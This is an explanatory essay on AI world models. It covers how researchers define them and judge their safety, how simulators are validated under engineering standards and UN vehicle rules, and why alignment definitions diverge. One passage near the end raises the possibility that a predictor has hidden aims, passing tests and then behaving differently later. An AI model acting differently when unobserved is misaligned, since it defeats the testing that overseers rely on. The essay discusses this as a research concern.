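Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, review more than 400 works and find that "world model" means different things to different research communities. A computer vision researcher may judge a model by how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task. Chu and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of rules that predictions may have to obey: physical laws, the logic of software, social norms and beliefs, and scientific mechanisms that people only partly know. When a model predicts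 what a website will do next, the relevant rules are those of software, and a prediction that shows a purchase going through with an expired card would break them.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power. It also describes a split between researchers who want a model mainly to understand the present and those who want it mainly to predict the future. A model built for understanding may represent a scene correctly but draw it badly, while one built for prediction may draw realistic scenes but lose track of objects that are out of view.

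The Shanghai team puts understanding first, while Chu and colleagues judge world models by the decisions they make possible. Their surveys from the same year were both meant to clarify the term, but they use different standards.

There is more agreement that accurate prediction isn't enough for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, draw this conclusion from a review of 163 works. They divide the use of a world model into six stages. Their example is a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from its camera, which could go wrong like this:

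1. **Data and observations:** The camera records the obstacle before something blocks the view.
2. **State and memory:** The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position.
3. **Dynamics and imagination:** The world model predicts a clear path.
4. **Evaluation and planning:** The planner chooses that path.
5. **Action and control:** A delay leaves the robot too little time to stop.
6. **Feedback and update:** The record of the collision enters the data for later training.

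Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong, which here is the second stage. The prediction of a clear path may have been reasonable given the information in the robot's memory, so retraining the model on better physics wouldn't fix the problem.

They also define an error as decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plans are allowed or which looks safest. Suppose a robot must stay at least 30 centimetres from people. Predicting a distance of 60 centimetres when the true distance is 90 doesn't change whether the plan is allowed. Predicting 35 when the true distance is 25 makes a forbidden plan look safe, even though this error is smaller and adds less to the average prediction error.

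Few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequences, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their review. They therefore separate evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, executed behaviour and long-term operation. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, reaches a similar view from safety engineering. Prediction estimates what is likely to happen, while safety assurance requires justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe, even when its assumptions fail. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a journey and whether their tests still apply. According to Zou, current world models usually leave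 such assumptions and limits outside the model.

### Validity for a stated use

In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that AI governance has mostly dealt with the content that systems generate and the actions they may take. They argue that world models add another concern, the validity of the learned environment, meaning whether it matches reality closely enough to train a system, test one or guide a decision. This standard doesn't require a definition of alignment.

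One of their examples is a car trained in a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Suppose the model assumes a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.6 on wet roads, but the real value is 0.4. A car that brakes from speed $v$ travels

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

before it stops. At 20 metres per second, that is 34 metres in the model and 51 metres in reality. If the car learns to brake when an obstacle is 40 metres away, it will pass the test in the model and crash on a real road. Testing in the same model that trained the car can't reveal the error.

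Zhang and colleagues discuss benchmarks that range from VBench, which measures visual quality, to WorldArena, which also tests usefulness for robots. They conclude that policymakers can't rely on any of them to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical uses. This is a judgement from a short review, and they don't specify what score or test would be adequate. But evidence about the benchmarks supports their conclusion. An audit of Physics-IQ changed its ranking of models considerably, and tests of visual quality don't measure whether a policy will work on a real robot.

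The brief discloses that its co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs and that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google. The advice that rigid regulation would be premature might favour these companies, though the finding that current tests are inadequate doesn't obviously do so.

Zhang and colleagues want evaluation to get stricter as a model comes closer to affecting the physical world. A convincing picture is enough for concept art, but a simulator for planning infrastructure needs correct geometry and physics, and a planner inside a robot needs repeated tests in varied real conditions. They would base safeguards on how a model is used, because one network may do all three jobs and because developers can easily game thresholds set by model type.

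Zhang and colleagues also want independent evaluation, including scrutiny of who chooses the test conditions. A city that buys a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the seller's simulator, since only the seller knows the details of the sensors and their past failures. The city then can't tell whether the shuttle is safe in general or only in the situations the seller picked. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues would keep requiring rigorous field tests.

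Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a legal commentary on the brief, turns this idea into duties for whoever deploys a system. The duty to validate would begin when a model's output moves equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification. The deployer would have to test a simulation-trained system in the real world before relying on it, and find out where the simulation stops being reliable. The deployer would also have to keep a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did, and protect the simulation from tampering.

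The commentary ends with questions for deployers, such as who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment. These questions are useful for contracts and accident investigations. But the framework isn't law and sets no numerical limits, so two companies could answer every question and still accept very different error rates.

### How engineers assess a simulator

Engineers already assess whether a model is valid for a stated use. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computational models of medical devices. Under it, engineers first state the question and how they will use the model to answer it. They then consider how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater this combined risk, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

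The UN's vehicle rules use nearly the same two factors. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. An annex describes how to assess the credibility of simulations that manufacturers use as evidence for approval. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a learned simulator to test how its system brakes for pedestrians. The assessment would go roughly like this:

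1. **Management.** The manufacturer records each version of the simulator, the origin of its data and the training of the staff who use it. Every result should be traceable to the version that produced it.
2. **Scope.** The manufacturer states what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid, for example only on dry roads in daylight. It also justifies how far simulated results may differ from real ones.
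3. **Criticality.** The manufacturer rates how much the simulation influences the product and how serious a mistake would be. The rating determines whether the simulator needs a full assessment, and a test of braking for pedestrians probably would.
4. **Verification.** Engineers check that the software correctly implements the intended model and estimate its numerical errors. They also vary the inputs to see which ones affect the results most.
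5. **Validation.** The manufacturer compares simulated tests with physical ones, using measures such as the moment when braking starts. An independent assessor audits the documents and may run further tests.
6. **Uncertainty.** Engineers work out how uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the model's structure affects the result, then add a safety margin if needed.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the simulated car stops 1.5 metres before the pedestrian. Uncertainty about tyre grip contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, and uncertainty about sensor delay contributes 0.3 metres. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.67$ metres. A manufacturer that requires a margin of two standard deviations needs 1.34 metres, so the car passes by 16 centimetres.

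Most of these steps suit a learned world model, but verification is a problem. Engineers can verify a conventional simulator by comparing its code with the equations it is supposed to solve. A video model has no such equations, so correct code is little evidence that its physics is right. Wang and colleagues write that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

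Varying the inputs still works and can reveal serious faults. In the ramp experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, changing the stated friction had no effect on whether the cube slid. That fault would disqualify the model from any use where friction matters.

The UN annex is also weaker than a list of steps may suggest, because most of its provisions use the word "should" and the manufacturer proposes the measures and the acceptable error.

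In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, company safety management and monitoring. The forum therefore agreed on how manufacturers should justify their claims but did not set a single test that every simulator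 must pass.

### Why researchers have not agreed

Researchers tend to define alignment by what they can measure. Pu and colleagues use coins and spinners, whose odds are known. Zollicoffer and colleagues use ramps and pendulums because equations give the answer. Ma and colleagues have records of real robot trials, so they compare success rates. Bai and colleagues, whose imagined society has no real counterpart, propose no measurement.

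The most useful measurement for a planner is usually missing because it concerns actions nobody took. A robot that can choose among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 2,500 robot trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, trying each sequence once would take 4,000 hours, and one trial of a sequence wouldn't show its odds of success. People also can't return a robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state each time. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for complete measurements, and they choose different ones.

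Even with perfect measurements, the definitions would have to cover very different kinds of models. Nobody can watch a latent model's predictions to check whether a ball rolls uphill. A model that generates landscapes for people to explore may have no policies to rank. Internal alignment, as Zollicoffer and colleagues define it, applies only to models that make the same prediction in two forms.

The uses also conflict. A cartoon animator, an engineer who estimates accident rates and someone trying to prove that a robot is safe may want different outputs from the same starting scene, and better measurement wouldn't change that.

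A driving simulator also has no single principal. Under the UN annex, the manufacturer proposes an acceptable error and an assessor reviews the evidence. The driver relies on the result, and a pedestrian bears much of the risk without any say. The manufacturer might accept an error that the pedestrian would not. Zhang and colleagues add workers, such as crane operators, whose skills a simulation captures and who may lose influence to the company that owns the model. Anyone defining alignment by what "the principal" wants would first have to choose among these people.

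Researchers also disagree about whether a predictor can have aims. LeCun leaves goals to other parts of the system, while Bengio and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues take seriously that a predictor might have harmful aims. A definition based on accuracy may be enough if predictors have no aims, but if they can have them, the definition would miss a model that predicts well during testing and behaves differently later. Tests of ordinary outputs can't settle the question, because models with and without aims could both pass them.

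### Whether a shared definition is necessary

Judging by the vehicle rules, the field could manage without a shared definition. Two manufacturers can use different measures for different products, as long as each explains its choice and an assessor can check the results. The findings of Pu and colleagues would be just as informative if they had called the property "outcome accuracy". A single official definition might even do harm. If it required only plausible videos, developers could meet it by always choosing the most plausible candidate. In the earlier example, choosing this way made the coin land on heads 99.6% of the time.

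This works best when one company knows exactly how it will use a model. The developer of a general-purpose model can't validate every use in advance. If it advertises the model as "aligned" because its videos obey physics, a robotics company may assume the model also predicts success rates correctly. The robotics company could run its own tests, but it would need to know what the developer had already checked.

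Even specialists who assess simulations for a stated use need some common terms. France reported on a May 2026 workshop about virtual vehicle testing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists what the participants still had to agree on, including definitions, uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. These specialists can check a simulated car against a real one on a test track, which is much easier than checking a general-purpose world model.

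A common format for claims would solve much of this problem without a common definition. Wang and colleagues propose that each claim state the operating conditions and model version, what a method changes, how researchers measured it and on what test data, and how far they followed the consequences. In this format, one of the benchmark results would read roughly: "Cosmos 3 Super, at its default settings, made 50 videos of each of 25 scenes whose outcomes have known odds. Its average distance from those odds was 20.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, based on the 20 scenes with enough readable videos. The test covered predictions only, not plans or robot behaviour." A robotics company could then see that the score doesn't measure how often a robot will drop a mug.

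The format is less helpful for questions about aims and values. A developer can report that a model passed every test, but this doesn't show whether the model would behave differently outside those tests. For a simulated society, people would still have to decide which values it should follow.
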